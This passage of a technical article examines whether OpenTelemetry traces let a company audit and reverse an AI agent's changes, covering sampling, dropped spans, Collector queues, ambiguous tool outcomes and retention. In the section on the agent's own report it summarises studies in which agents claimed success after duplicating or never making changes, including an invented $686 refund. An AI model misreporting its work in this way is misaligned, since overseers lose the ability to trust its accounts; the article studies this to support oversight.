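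Some tools don't belong on either list. A shell tool runs whatever command the model writes, so the same tool name can cover listing a directory and deleting it. The arguments would help only if the company records them, and even then a command such as `python cleanup.py` doesn't show what the script does. The company would therefore have to keep every run that uses the shell, which for a coding agent could be nearly all of them.

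The rule also misses any tool that the application runs without instrumentation. To catch those runs, the company could keep every trace in which a model call's span shows that the model stopped to call a tool. This would cover both reads and writes.

Head sampling is less suitable because the sampler decides before the model has chosen any tools. A developer could write a sampler that ignores the earlier decision and makes a new one for each tool span. However, OpenTelemetry's April 2026 conventions list only the operation name, `execute_tool`, as an attribute that instrumentation should provide when it creates the span. The instrumentation may add the tool's name after the sampler has run. The sampler does receive the span's own name, which should include the tool's name, but a library might not follow that recommendation.

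Sampling by application is easier than sampling by tool. OpenTelemetry gives an example of sampling rules, still in development, that keep every trace from a shop's checkout, none from its health checks and 10% of the rest. A company could likewise keep every agent run while continuing to sample ordinary web traffic.

### Filtering in the Collector

Operators can also remove individual spans from a trace by writing conditions for the Collector's filter processor. The processor drops any span that meets at least one condition, as Honeycomb explains. OpenTelemetry's *OTTL context inference comes to the Filter Processor* describes a simpler way to write these conditions, available since release 0.146.0.

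In October, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts OpenTelemetry, published advice titled *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026). It describes an AI coding agent's output as a "wall of text" that is expensive to store and hard to understand. An earlier CNCF article, *Telemetry that matters* (2026), explains that the goal during an incident is to find the data that shows the cause and the effect on users, rather than to look at everything. This advice is reasonable for diagnosing a fault, but risky for a company that may have to reverse an agent's changes.

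A common filter removes successful health checks, the automatic requests that test whether a server is running. An example on DZone, a site for software developers, drops checks that return a success code and keeps the failures, which can help engineers find a faulty server. A successful health check changes nothing, so little is lost by dropping it. If an operator applied the same filter to tool calls, it would remove all the successful updates and deletions.

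Even a filter that drops only read calls can make a repair harder, because it also removes any old values those calls returned. Unlike sampling, filtering leaves the rest of the trace in the store, so if a filter removed the bulk delete's span, an investigator would see the model calls before and after it and might not notice that anything was missing.

A company that wants less data could start by removing repeated copies of the conversation text, which instrumentation may record again with every model call. This keeps every tool call intact as long as the tool spans include their own arguments and results.

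### What it would cost to keep everything

The cost depends heavily on how much content the company records. The estimate below covers the support agent's 40-minute run, with 50 tool calls, 51 model calls and one root span. It assumes that a span without content takes 1 KB and that each tool call adds 2,000 characters of arguments and results to the conversation. The bulk delete adds about 47,000 more characters, and 30 model calls follow it.

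| What the company records | Size per run | 100,000 runs a month |
|---|---|---|
| Spans without content | 0.1 MB | 10 GB |
| Arguments and results on tool spans only | 0.25 MB | 25 GB |
| The whole conversation on every model call | 4 MB | 400 GB |

At an assumed price of $0.50 per gigabyte, loading 100,000 runs into a searchable trace store would cost $5, $12.50 or $200 a month. Real prices vary widely, and a vendor that charges by the span would bill for 10.2 million spans in each case. Most runs would be shorter than this one and contain no bulk delete.

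Storing every run with the arguments and results of its tool calls takes 25 GB, while storing 10% of runs with their whole conversations takes 40 GB. The company would pay less to keep every tool call than to keep the sample.

OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling for systems that produce 1,000 or more traces a second, and avoiding it for those that produce only tens of small traces a second. An agent with 100,000 runs a month starts one about every 26 seconds. Its traces aren't small, but their number alone is no reason to sample. An MLflow article advises against sampling agent runs because the same prompt rarely produces the same output twice, and a discarded trace may have been the only record of what the agent did. The argument is good, though the article also promotes MLflow's own tracing platform for agents.

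For a company with 100 million such runs a month, the same assumptions give $12,500 for tool content and $200,000 for whole conversations, so the company would have a much stronger reason to sample. Both OpenTelemetry and MLflow suggest sending data that falls outside the sample to cheaper storage. The operator can do this by having the Collector copy every trace to an archive before tail sampling. Head sampling has to be off, because the Collector can't archive spans that the application never sends.

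## Spans lost before they are stored

A company that records every argument and keeps every agent run can still lose spans on the way to the trace store. A finished span normally waits in a queue in the application's memory, goes to the Collector as part of a batch, and waits in a second queue there before the Collector sends it on. Unlike sampling, these losses are unintended, and they come from full queues, network failures and crashes.

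The application defaults below come from OpenTelemetry, and the Collector defaults come from *Batching, Queuing, and Retries in the OpenTelemetry Collector*, a guide by the monitoring company Dash0.

| Place | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Queue | 2,048 spans |
| Application | Largest batch | 512 spans |
| Application | Delay between exports | 5 seconds |
| Application | Time limit for one export | 30 seconds |
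| Collector | Queue | 1,000 requests |
| Collector | Workers that send data | 10 |
| Collector | Time limit for one attempt | 5 seconds |
| Collector | Wait before the first retry | 5 seconds |
| Collector | Total time for retries | 300 seconds |

Products built on the Collector may use other values. Bindplane's *sending queue*, for example, gives a default of 5,000 batches.

### The queue inside the application

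When a tool call ends, the instrumentation closes its span and the OpenTelemetry SDK puts the span in the queue. The SDK sends a batch as soon as 512 spans are waiting, or after about five seconds if there are fewer. If the queue is full, the SDK drops new spans.

An agent is unlikely to fill this queue with its own steps. The invented support agent's 40-minute run has 102 spans, so the queue has room for 20 such runs. But one tool call could fill it. Suppose a cleanup tool deletes 5,000 records one at a time, the database library creates a span for each deletion, and the whole job takes less time than one export. About 512 spans are being exported and 2,048 fit in the queue, so the SDK drops the other 2,440 or so. The dropped spans probably include the tool's own, because a parent span usually ends after its children and so reaches the queue last.

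If the Collector is unreachable, the SDK cancels the export after 30 seconds and drops that batch. It sends only one batch at a time, so new spans pile up in the meantime.

Some libraries let the developer make the application wait until the queue has room instead of dropping spans. OpenTelemetry's Go library has an option for this in *batch_span_processor.go*, called `BlockOnQueueFull`, which is off by default.

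### Operations that never finish

The SDK's built-in processors export only finished spans. Until an operation ends, its span, including any arguments the instrumentation has added, exists only in the application's memory. If the process dies while the database is running the bulk delete, the trace store receives no span for that call, though the database may well complete the deletion.

Spans for long operations are the most likely to be lost. The root span of the support agent's run stays open for 40 minutes, so a crash at any point in the run destroys it. The agent's name and version are normally recorded on that span and not on the tool spans, so they are lost too.

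An orderly shutdown loses fewer spans. The SDK's shutdown function sends everything in the queue, and a developer can have the program call it when the operating system signals the program to stop. The function can run out of time, and it exports only finished spans, so open spans are lost unless the developer closes them first. If the machine runs out of memory, the operating system may kill the process before any shutdown code can run.

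### A process killed just after the bulk delete

Suppose the bulk delete is the support agent's 21st tool call, and the operating system kills the agent's process shortly afterwards.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:19:58.0 | The SDK exports a batch, which empties the queue |
| 10:19:59.8 | The 21st model call ends with a request for the bulk delete, and its span joins the queue |
| 10:20:00.0 | The bulk delete starts |
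| 10:20:00.4 | The database has deleted 1,200 records, and the tool's span joins the queue |
| 10:20:00.5 | The next model call starts |
| 10:20:02.0 | The operating system kills the process |
| 10:20:03.0 | The next export would have been due at the earliest |

The trace store has 40 spans, for the first 20 model calls and the first 20 tool calls. The spans for the deletion and the model call that requested it are missing because both were waiting in the same queue. The root span and the span for the next model call are also missing because they were still open. An investigator would see a run that apparently crashed before the agent deleted anything.

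The company may still have some evidence if the agent reached the database through a separate MCP server. The server has its own process and queue, so its span for the deletion survives the agent's crash. That span has the same trace identifier as the other 40 spans.

A developer can shorten the period in which a crash can destroy finished spans by using OpenTelemetry's simple processor, which exports each span as soon as it ends instead of in batches. If each export held up the agent for 20 milliseconds, 102 spans would add about two seconds to a 40-minute run. That delay seems small, although a slow Collector would make it much longer.

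Alternatively, the program could call the SDK's flush function after each of the 12 calls that change something. OpenTelemetry advises flushing only where it is absolutely necessary, such as in cloud functions whose provider may suspend the process before it exports its spans. An agent that deletes customer records seems like another reasonable case. Neither method helps if the process terminates during the deletion itself. To cover that case, the company would need a record written before the call.

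### Why the agent carries on without a record

OpenTelemetry's libraries follow the rule that a fault in telemetry should not stop the application. The code that receives a finished span runs on the application's own thread, so OpenTelemetry says it should not block or throw an exception. The rule makes sense for a shop, which would rather lose traces than stop selling.

An audit system can follow the opposite rule and block any action it can't record. In Microsoft's SQL Server database, for example, the `FAIL_OPERATION` audit setting makes an audited command fail if the database can't write the audit entry. Under this rule, a full disk would have stopped the support agent from deleting the 1,200 records, but it would also have stopped legitimate work until somebody freed up space. A company could limit the disruption by applying the rule only to tools that change data, so the agent could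 still look up customers and answer questions.

No queue setting can make a trace log a change before it happens, because the SDK exports the span only after the tool call has ended. Even if the application waits for the trace store to confirm every span, a tool call that deletes records will already have deleted them by the time the application notices a missing confirmation.

### The Collector's queue and retries

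Once spans reach the Collector, they enter a queue in front of the exporter. By default, the queue holds 1,000 requests, each of which may contain one span or several hundred. Ten workers take requests from the queue and send them to the trace store. If an attempt fails for a reason that may be temporary, such as an overloaded server, the worker waits five seconds and tries again. Each wait is 1.5 times as long as the previous one, up to 30 seconds. After 300 seconds, the worker drops the data. pkg.go.dev's *Exporter Helper* (2025) lists the same 30-second and 300-second limits. If the trace store rejects the data as invalid, the worker drops it without retrying.

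Suppose the trace store is down for 20 minutes while the Collector receives 12 requests a minute. All ten workers are soon stuck retrying. Each drops its request after five minutes and takes another, so about 30 of the 240 requests are lost by the end of the outage. The other 210 reach the store after it recovers. Because the workers take the oldest requests first, the lost ones form a single gap that covers roughly the first two and a half minutes of the outage.

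At 120 requests a minute, the queue fills in a little over eight minutes, and from then on the Collector drops most new requests on arrival. Of the 2,400 requests in those 20 minutes, about 1,400 never reach the store.

The operator can set the Collector to block when its queue is full instead of dropping data. In a long outage, the Collector then stops accepting spans, the queues inside the applications fill up, and the SDKs start dropping spans there. Dash0 points out that these losses are often invisible, while losses in the Collector appear in its metrics.

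By default, the Collector keeps its queue in memory, so a crash or restart empties it. If an operator puts the queue on disk instead, the Collector writes data to a file before trying to send it and resumes from that file after a restart. OpenTelemetry warns that data can still be lost if the disk fails or fills up, or if the trace store stays unavailable for longer than the retry limit. Dash0 considers it worthwhile to remove that limit when the queue is on disk.

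A disk queue can also fail when a Collector gets its login credentials from an authentication extension, because the queue doesn't save those credentials with the data. After a restart, the Collector may send the saved spans without them, and the trace store will reject the request. Dash0 recommends putting fixed credentials in the exporter's configuration.

### The end of the batch processor

For years, the Collector usually had a batch processor ahead of this queue. The processor, part of the Collector since 2019, combines small requests into larger ones and splits those that are too large. In November 2026, OpenTelemetry announced the processor's retirement in *Deprecating the Collector Batch Processor* (2026).

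The batch processor reports success too early, which is the main problem for anyone who needs a complete record. *告別 Batch Processor* (雷N, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the move away from this processor, traces the problem through the source code. When a request arrives, the processor puts it in memory and immediately returns a success response to the sender. If the later export fails, the processor logs a warning and discards the error. The application has already deleted its own copy of the spans, so it can't send them again. A crash also loses everything the processor is holding, even if the operator keeps the queue after it on disk.

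雷N gives two more reasons. The processor sends data downstream from a single loop, so one slow export delays everything behind it. It also measures batches by number of items rather than size. Its default batch of 8,192 spans is about 1.6 MB at 200 bytes per span, but 1.6 GB at 200 KB per span. Agent spans containing whole conversations can approach 200 KB, and a 1.6 GB batch would exceed a trace store's usual limit or exhaust the Collector's memory.

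The replacement moves batching into the exporter, after the queue. Dash0 explains that when the queue is on disk, the Collector saves the data before it confirms receipt, so killing the process doesn't lose it. Operators who want a separate component can use a new one called `queue_batch`. According to 雷N, most exporters will batch by default from February 2027, and the old processor will be removed in May 2027. An earlier plan was to remove it from the standard Collector in October 2026, so the dates may change again.

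Changing to the new arrangement doesn't by itself prevent losses, because the queue stays in memory unless the operator adds storage, and an exporter's own queue still drops data when full. In *[RFC] Batch processor migration*, jmacd (2026) first proposed making exporters block instead, but withdrew the proposal after a reviewer objected. Under the revised plan, only the new processor blocks by default, and it also makes the sender wait until the destination has accepted the data.

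That waiting mode can't be combined with a disk queue. For an agent, the disk queue looks like the better choice, because with the waiting mode a long outage of the trace store would cause spans to be lost in the agent's own process. Companies often run a small Collector beside each application and a larger central one that forwards the data, and as 雷N notes, usually only the central Collector has a disk. A span then has to pass through the memory of two processes before it is saved to disk.

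### Broken links between agents, servers and shells

Spans can also reach the trace store but be missing from the trace. A program that doesn't receive the trace identifier starts a new trace, so a search for the original identifier won't find the program's spans.

A trace can miss actions when one agent gives work to another. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM in which an orchestrator passes requests to specialised agents. Five of its six agents record their model and tool calls, but each writes its own log, so following one request means joining the logs of all the agents involved. Siddharth and colleagues note that the request could be followed directly if the agents passed trace identifiers to each other. If the support agent had asked a separate data-cleaning agent to remove inactive customers, its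 own trace might show one successful request to that agent and no deletion. Calls to MCP servers have the same problem when the client or server doesn't support passing the identifiers.

Shell commands are harder to trace because there may be no message in which to put an identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Help us stabilize environment variable context propagation* (2026) gives the example of a workflow program that starts a shell, which launches a build tool, which starts test processes. Without a shared way to pass along the trace identifiers, the spans from each process can end up in separate traces. OpenTelemetry proposes passing the identifiers in environment variables, named values that a process normally passes to any process it starts. It was still working to stabilise the method in September 2026.

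A coding agent might run `python cleanup.py`, a script that deletes database records. If the script has instrumentation and reads the environment variables that carry the trace identifiers, its database spans join the agent's trace. The spans won't join if the agent runs the script through `sudo`, which removes most environment variables by default, or on another machine over a remote connection, which usually doesn't forward them. A job that the agent schedules for later won't inherit the variables either, because the scheduler starts it. OpenTelemetry can also pass along values that a developer chooses, such as the company's own identifier for the run, but these are passed along the same way as the trace identifiers and are lost at the same points. A database account that only the agent uses would be more dependable, because the database could link the deletions to the agent even if the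 trace didn't.

### Duplicate spans from retries

Retries can also put the same span in the trace store twice. If the store takes six seconds to save a batch, the Collector cancels the request after five and treats it as a failure. It then sends the batch again, and the store may keep both copies. A disk queue can have the same effect if the Collector crashes after sending a batch but before removing it from the file. The new design therefore loses fewer spans but creates more duplicates. Dash0 describes it as closer to at-least-once delivery, in which a sender repeats a message until it receives confirmation.

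Both copies of a span have the same trace and span identifiers, so a program can match them and keep only one. It shouldn't remove spans just because they have the same tool name and arguments. If the agent called a tool twice, the two calls have different span identifiers, and each may have changed something. Duplicates matter most for actions that need compensation. A repair program that counted two copies of the refund's span as two refunds might try to recover the money from the customer twice.

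### Signs of a gap

OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) warns that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Every service can be running with few errors while one transfer between them silently drops events. An investigator who finds no bulk deletes in the trace store for August needs some way to tell whether none occurred or their records were lost.

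A stored span whose parent is missing is one sign that spans were lost. In the example of the killed process, all 40 stored spans refer to a root span that never arrived. But a parent can also be missing because sampling removed it, or because the run is still in progress and the root span arrives last. This sign can also be absent when a span is lost. Spans don't list their children, so if only the bulk delete's span is lost and it had no child spans, the trace looks complete.

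The OpenTelemetry Collector counts the spans that it couldn't put in its queue, and a rise in that count means it is losing data. It also counts failed sends, but these don't always mean lost data because a retry may succeed later. An operator has to watch these counts as well as the Collector's health check because, as Praveen K B (2026) points out in *OTel Collector metrics*, a Collector can pass that check while its queue fills up. OpenTelemetry has also defined a metric for the number of spans waiting in the application's own queue, but it is still in development, so a library may not provide it.

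These counters show how many spans the Collector dropped, but not which agent run they came from. A company that finds 300 dropped spans on 12 August would have to treat every run from that period as possibly incomplete. No counter would have included the four spans lost when the operating system killed the support agent's process, because the SDK never dropped them. They disappeared with the process, along with any count it kept in memory.

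OpenTelemetry generates span identifiers at random, so a missing one leaves no visible gap. If the agent's program numbered its tool calls from 1 to 50 in a custom attribute, an investigator who found 20 and 22 would know that call 21 was missing. Numbering would not help if the missing calls came at the end of a run. In the crash example, the last stored call is number 20, and an investigator could not tell from the numbers that there was a 21st. A final record with the total number of calls would solve this for runs that finish normally. If a run has no final record, the company should assume that the agent may have done more than the trace shows.

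Datadog uses a related method inside its own systems. It divides its pipeline into segments, gives every payload (a unit of submitted data) a unique identifier, and records when each payload enters and leaves a segment. If the number of payloads entering a segment matches the number leaving, the segment has lost nothing. The identifiers ensure that a payload sent twice is counted only once. This method can't detect the loss of a span that disappeared in the agent's memory, because that span never entered the pipeline.

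## What a trace shows of an action's outcome

Even if the company records every argument and result in full, keeps every agent run and loses no spans, the trace describes each tool call only from the caller's side. The change happens elsewhere, in a database or at a payment provider, so a span without an error can mean several different things.

### Three facts behind one "success"

When the support agent closes a customer's account, a repair depends on three separate facts:

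- The tool returned, which means that the program running it received an answer.
- The target system accepted the request.
- The intended state now holds, so the account really is closed.

Usually the call reports success, the action takes effect, and the system is still in the intended state later, but any of these can fail while the others hold. A refund call can return an error even though the payment provider accepted the request and paid the customer. An account closed at 10:14 can be open again at 10:20 because a colleague reopened it.

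In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) call a tool atomic if its response faithfully describes the change in state. They argue that most agent software assumes every tool is atomic, and that real systems often break this assumption.

The standard attribute for results doesn't help separate the three facts, because OpenTelemetry defines it as whatever a successful tool call returned. The instrumentation copies that value and never queries the target. OpenTelemetry's example is a weather forecast, and for a tool that only reads, the returned value is the whole outcome. For an update, the tool's developer chooses what to return, which might be the new record, a count or just "OK".

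*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rated tracing as only partial evidence of an action's real impact, because an auditor still has to make inferences or combine the trace with other sources. The paper promotes its own record format, which it gave the top rating, but OpenTelemetry's definition of tracing supports the partial rating.

In each of the following cases, the span leaves at least one of the three facts open:

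| Case | What the span contains | What to check elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the change took effect | An error type such as `timeout`, and normally no result | The target system's record of the request |
| Job accepted but unfinished | No error, and perhaps a job identifier | The job's final status |
| Partly completed batch | An error, or a success with a count | Every item in the batch |
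| Error inside a successful response | No error type, with the message in the result | Whether the target changed at all |
| Action repeated after a retry | One or more spans, which may not match the number of changes | The number of changes in the target |
| Further changes triggered by the first | The first change only | The target system's own log of changes |

### Timeouts

The span for the support agent's refund would look the same if the request had never reached the payment provider. Agents often run a lookup after a timeout, and the lookup has its own span, but an empty result doesn't prove that the request failed. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) lists three situations that fit a timeout followed by "not found": the request may have failed permanently, it may still be on its way, or it may have already taken effect while the lookup read an out-of-date copy of the data.

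Applied to a refund, their scoring gives the following numbers of payments to the customer:

| What the agent did next | Request failed for good | Request took effect later | Request had already taken effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retried with the same idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retried with a different key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The support agent didn't retry, so its trace is consistent with either no refund or one refund. Only a retry with the same key would let the investigator narrow this to a single number of refunds, and only if the provider ignores repeat requests with that key.

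*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how badly this ambiguity misleads agents. Li built LIMBO, a simulation of six services such as billing, email and support tickets, and injected faults into them. A program then compared each of 25,930 runs, across nine models, with a ledger of every change the services had made. When a change had taken effect and only the response was lost, the six strongest models repeated the change in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had taken effect before trying again. When the request was delayed and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the same models repeated the change in 56% of runs. Typically they checked before the change had taken effect, found nothing and sent the request again.

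Li also proves that looking can't solve this problem without a known limit on how long a request can take. Suppose that an agent always completes its task within ten minutes when the original request has failed. To do so, it must send the request again within those ten minutes. Now suppose that the original request is merely slow and takes effect after 20 minutes. Everything the agent sees in the first ten minutes is the same as before, so it sends the second request here too, and both take effect. (The proof covers actions that are harmful to repeat and that don't accept an idempotency key.)

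An investigator who reads the trace a week later can determine the outcome more easily than the agent could, because the original request has almost certainly finished or failed by then. But the outcome is in the payment provider's records. The trace may even contain a lookup that correctly found no refund a minute before the refund went through.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to recovery from traces. It ran 2,880 pairs of trials across 12 business workflows with two small open models. Each pair had one normal run and one in which the response to a completed change was lost. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs, and in the pairs where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the fault 46.7% of the time. One of the three recovery methods kept a journal of the agent's own calls and, by design, couldn't query the target system. Like a trace,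 the journal listed the requests but couldn't show which of them had taken effect. This method caused duplicate changes in 51.7% of trials, close to the 53.3% for blind retries.

### Jobs accepted but not finished

Large deletions often run in the background. Suppose the bulk delete tool had submitted a job and returned `{"status": "accepted", "job_id": "job_318"}` after 0.2 seconds. Its span would have no error and would end when the database queued the job, perhaps several minutes before the database deleted the first record. An investigator who ordered the changes by span time could place the deletion before an update that actually came first.

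*Callability Is Not Operability* (Zihao Wang, 2026) describes a test system that separately logs when the target accepts a request, starts the work, makes the change permanent and sends its response. An ordinary tool span ends at whichever of these points the tool waits for, and no standard attribute records which one.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol has an extension for long jobs. As Zihao Wang explains, the client gets a lasting handle for checking on, updating or cancelling a job. If the agent checks on the job before finishing its own run, a later span may contain the job's final status. Otherwise, someone has to look up `job_318` in the database's own job history, which they can do only if the company recorded the result containing that identifier.

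### Partly completed batches

A database can delete 1,200 records as one transaction, so either all of them are deleted or none are. Many batch tools instead process items one at a time. If the connection breaks halfway, the span shows a timeout even though 600 records are gone. LIMBO includes a fault in which the service carries out the first half of a batch and the agent sees a timeout. In an experiment with four models, agents duplicated some of the completed half in 25% of such runs.

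Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues note that a service may also return HTTP 200, the usual code for success, when it has applied only some of the changes. If the bulk delete returned `{"deleted": 1188}`, the investigator would know that 12 of the 1,200 records might remain, but not which ones. Restoring all 1,200 from a backup would overwrite any that remained, including edits made since the backup. The company should therefore look up every identifier in the live database first.

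Even the existence of a record may not prove that a change was complete. In one task from Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, an agent records an invoice, and a partial failure can leave a row with missing fields. Their check therefore compared the invoice number and amount in addition to confirming that the row existed.

### Errors inside successful responses

Some tools report an error in their return value instead of raising an exception. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, requires each simulated tool to return either `"success": True` with data or `"success": False` with an error message. Instrumentation that detects only exceptions treats both as normal returns.

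Suppose `update_customer` works this way, and one of the ten updates fails because the customer doesn't exist. The span has the status Unset and no error type, and its result is `{"success": false, "error": "not_found"}`. If the company doesn't record results, this span has the same fields as one for a successful update, and the investigator would include the failed update in the repair. A developer can prevent this by having the code around the tool set the span's status to Error whenever the result contains `"success": false`.

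A server can also make a change and then return an error. In LIMBO, the strongest models repeated the change in 8% of these runs, and two weaker models did so in 47%. An investigator therefore can't safely exclude calls that returned errors from a repair, or assume that every call without an error changed something.

### Repeated actions

A trace can contain more spans than changes. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools that return the stored result of the first call when an idempotency key is repeated, for 24 hours by default. If the support agent's refund tool had worked this way, two successful refund spans could have meant one payment. A change can also occur without a successful span. In one UndoBench workflow, which changes a database's structure, the first attempt succeeded but its response was lost, and a uniqueness rule in the database blocked the second attempt. A trace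 of that run would show two errors, although the change was in place.

A trace can also have fewer spans than there were changes. Some networks occasionally deliver a request twice, and the caller receives one normal response. When Li simulated this, 74% of the strongest models' runs ended with a duplicate. The models received no error that would prompt a check, so only a key sent with the original request could have prevented the duplicate. Client libraries that retry automatically have a similar effect because they resend the request within a single tool call. When Li added such retries, the share of runs that completed the task without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. The trace would have one `execute_tool` span for each of these calls and would show the separate requests only if the network library had its own instrumentation.

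Checking that a system reached the intended state may not reveal that an agent repeated a write. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues ran 300 simulated trials. At the highest fault level, 96% of the ordinary agent's invoice runs ended with a correctly recorded invoice, but the agent had repeated a write in 76% of the runs. The high rate isn't surprising, because the agent was instructed to retry without checking. When a program checked the target before each retry, the rate was 20%.

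If the idempotency key is one of the tool's arguments, a trace that records full arguments will include it, even though OpenTelemetry has no separate attribute for it. The investigator should check whether the keys match exactly. In Li's experiments with slow requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The agent changed the key in two other retries, for example by adding `-retry1` to the end, and both caused duplicates.

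The way a prompt describes a key can affect whether a model uses it. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. The model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The test covered only four tasks.

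### Changes that trigger other changes

Business software often has rules that react to a change by making more changes. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and other internal work. The environment has more than 4,000 such rules and 55 longer workflows. In the paper's main example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to a user. One workflow lowers the user's security clearance if they have more than three items. This sets off another workflow, which takes away any equipment that the user is no longer cleared to have, but the agent sees only successful responses.

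A trace of this run would record the two assignments but none of the other changes. Reversing the assignments could still leave the user's clearance too low and the confiscated equipment missing. Writing the old values back might also trigger the same workflows again. The support agent's changes could spread in similar ways, since closing an account might cancel a subscription and deleting 1,200 customers might also delete their orders.

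Gupta and colleagues also gave agents a log of every change in the database, including those made by hidden workflows. Each entry records the table, the column, the old value and the new value, which is much closer to a change record than anything in a standard span. Agents with this log completed up to seven times as many tasks as those without it. Gupta and colleagues warn that such logs can be slow and expensive, and often require special access. A company that already keeps one should start its repair from that log and use the trace to identify which entries belong to the agent run.

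### The agent's own report

An agent usually ends its run with a message about what it has done, and a trace with full content includes that message. The message is poor evidence of the outcome. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate, and in 90% of these the agent reported the task as completed. In 80% it also listed no action as uncertain, so a reader would have had no reason to check.

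Agents also report changes that never happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that told a customer about a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. The paper also compared agents' claims with the database in AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, 75.8% of failed runs ended with a false claim of success. Another benchmark, *STAGE-Claw* (2026), evaluates agents by the state they leave behind in tools such as calendars and email. There, 95.4% of failed runs had missing, incomplete or misdirected writes. Both figures cover only failed runs, so they don't measure how common these errors are across all runs.

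Agents report more accurately when they can check the target. Zihao Wang tested three models with tools that sometimes reported success when the change hadn't happened, or failure when it had. Giving the models a way to verify the result reduced false final claims by an average of 27.8 percentage points. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek's model and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reports were already cautious enough to avoid these false claims. Each check also has its own span, which shows an investigator the state of the target shortly after the change. These experiments don't estimate how often such faults occur in ordinary use, because the researchers caused the faults deliberately or chose difficult tasks.

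### When an earlier read can supply the old value

None of this evidence about outcomes includes the prior state. The support agent's trace contains that state only if an earlier read happened to return it. The result of such a read is a safe source of the old value if it meets three conditions.

A trace can be used to restore a value only if it has the full result and the tool returned the value as the database stores it. A lookup that shows a phone number as `*** *** 4471` can't be used to restore the number.

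**The read covered every field that changed.** An update can change fields that aren't in its arguments. For instance, in a task used by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, activating a customer sets both a status and an activation date. Restoring only the status would leave the activation date in place.

A trace can seldom prove that nothing wrote to the affected fields between the agent's read and its change, because it normally contains only the agent's own calls. Suppose that the support agent looks up a customer at 10:05 and finds the status "active". At 10:09 a human colleague suspends the account because of suspected fraud, and at 10:14 the agent closes it. The trace contains the lookup and the closure but not the suspension. If the company reversed the closure by restoring "active", it would also lift the suspension.

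Shared data of this kind is common enough that researchers test agents on it. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reports results for telecom tasks in which a simulated user can change the same database as the agent. A read can also return data that is already out of date. Several of LIMBO's lookups lag two or three minutes behind the real data, as search indexes often do.

If the agent wrote to the field earlier in the run, the arguments of that call may be a better source than any read, though they too can be out of date if someone else has changed the field since.

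Suppose the lookup returns version 17 of the customer's record, and the update's arguments require the record to still be at version 17. If the database enforces this condition and the update succeeds, the trace proves that nobody changed the record in between. Such conditions also prevent some mistakes. In Zihao Wang's tests with outdated data and withdrawn permissions, tools with stronger checks of this sort reduced unsafe changes by 50 percentage points.

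### Which of the support agent's changes can be reversed

The support agent attempted 12 changes. Assume that the trace is complete and includes every argument and result. The answer depends on what the 38 reads returned, so suppose the agent opened the full records of six of the ten customers shortly before updating them. Two more appeared only in search results that didn't include their status. The agent took the last two customers' identifiers from the user's request and never looked them up. Each update changed only the status and returned `{"updated": 1}`.

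| Attempted changes | Old value in the trace | Evidence of the outcome | Reversible from the trace alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 updates after a full lookup | Yes | A count of 1 | Yes, if nobody else changed the status in between |
| 2 updates after a search | No | A count of 1 | No |
| 2 updates without a read | No | A count of 1 | No |
| 1 bulk delete | No | A count, if the tool returned one | No |
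| 1 refund | Not the obstacle | A timeout | No |

At best, the company can reverse six of the 12 attempted changes, or six of the 1,211 things it has to repair. The trace doesn't prove that even these six are safe to reverse. `update_customer` takes no version number, so the company needs to know from another source that only the agent was writing to the status field. As with any reversal, it also has to check each customer's current status first.

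The trace of the bulk delete lists the identifiers of all 1,200 records but not their contents, so the company needs a backup to restore them. The company can then use the trace to identify which records to restore.

The trace does not show whether the customer received the refund, but the recorded arguments identify the payment, so someone can ask the provider. If the customer has received the money, the company can only compensate for the refund, not reverse it.

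## Retention, alteration and record-keeping duties

Tracing platforms keep traces only for a set retention period, often a few weeks or less, and companies may find a harmful change much later than that. Someone with enough access can also delete or alter a trace before it expires.

### How long platforms keep traces

LangSmith keeps new traces for 14 days unless the customer changes the setting, and traces with extended retention for 400 days, according to LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* LangChain deletes a trace's inputs and outputs within a day of its expiry, and support staff can't restore them. Some metadata remains, and LangSmith's monitoring charts still use it. The company in the invented example might still see on a chart that its support agent was busy on 12 August, but not what the agent did.

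Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* gives 15 or 30 days, depending on the customer's plan, for the spans it indexes for searching. Splunk keeps raw traces for eight days. Both figures are for ordinary application tracing, and the vendors' products for AI agents may have different limits. If the support agent's run took place on 12 August 2026, its trace would expire on these dates:

| Platform and setting | Retention | Expiry |
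|---|---|---|
| Splunk, raw traces | 8 days | 20 August 2026 |
| LangSmith, base | 14 days | 26 August 2026 |
| Datadog, indexed spans | 15 or 30 days | 27 August or 11 September 2026 |
| LangSmith, extended | 400 days | 16 September 2027 |

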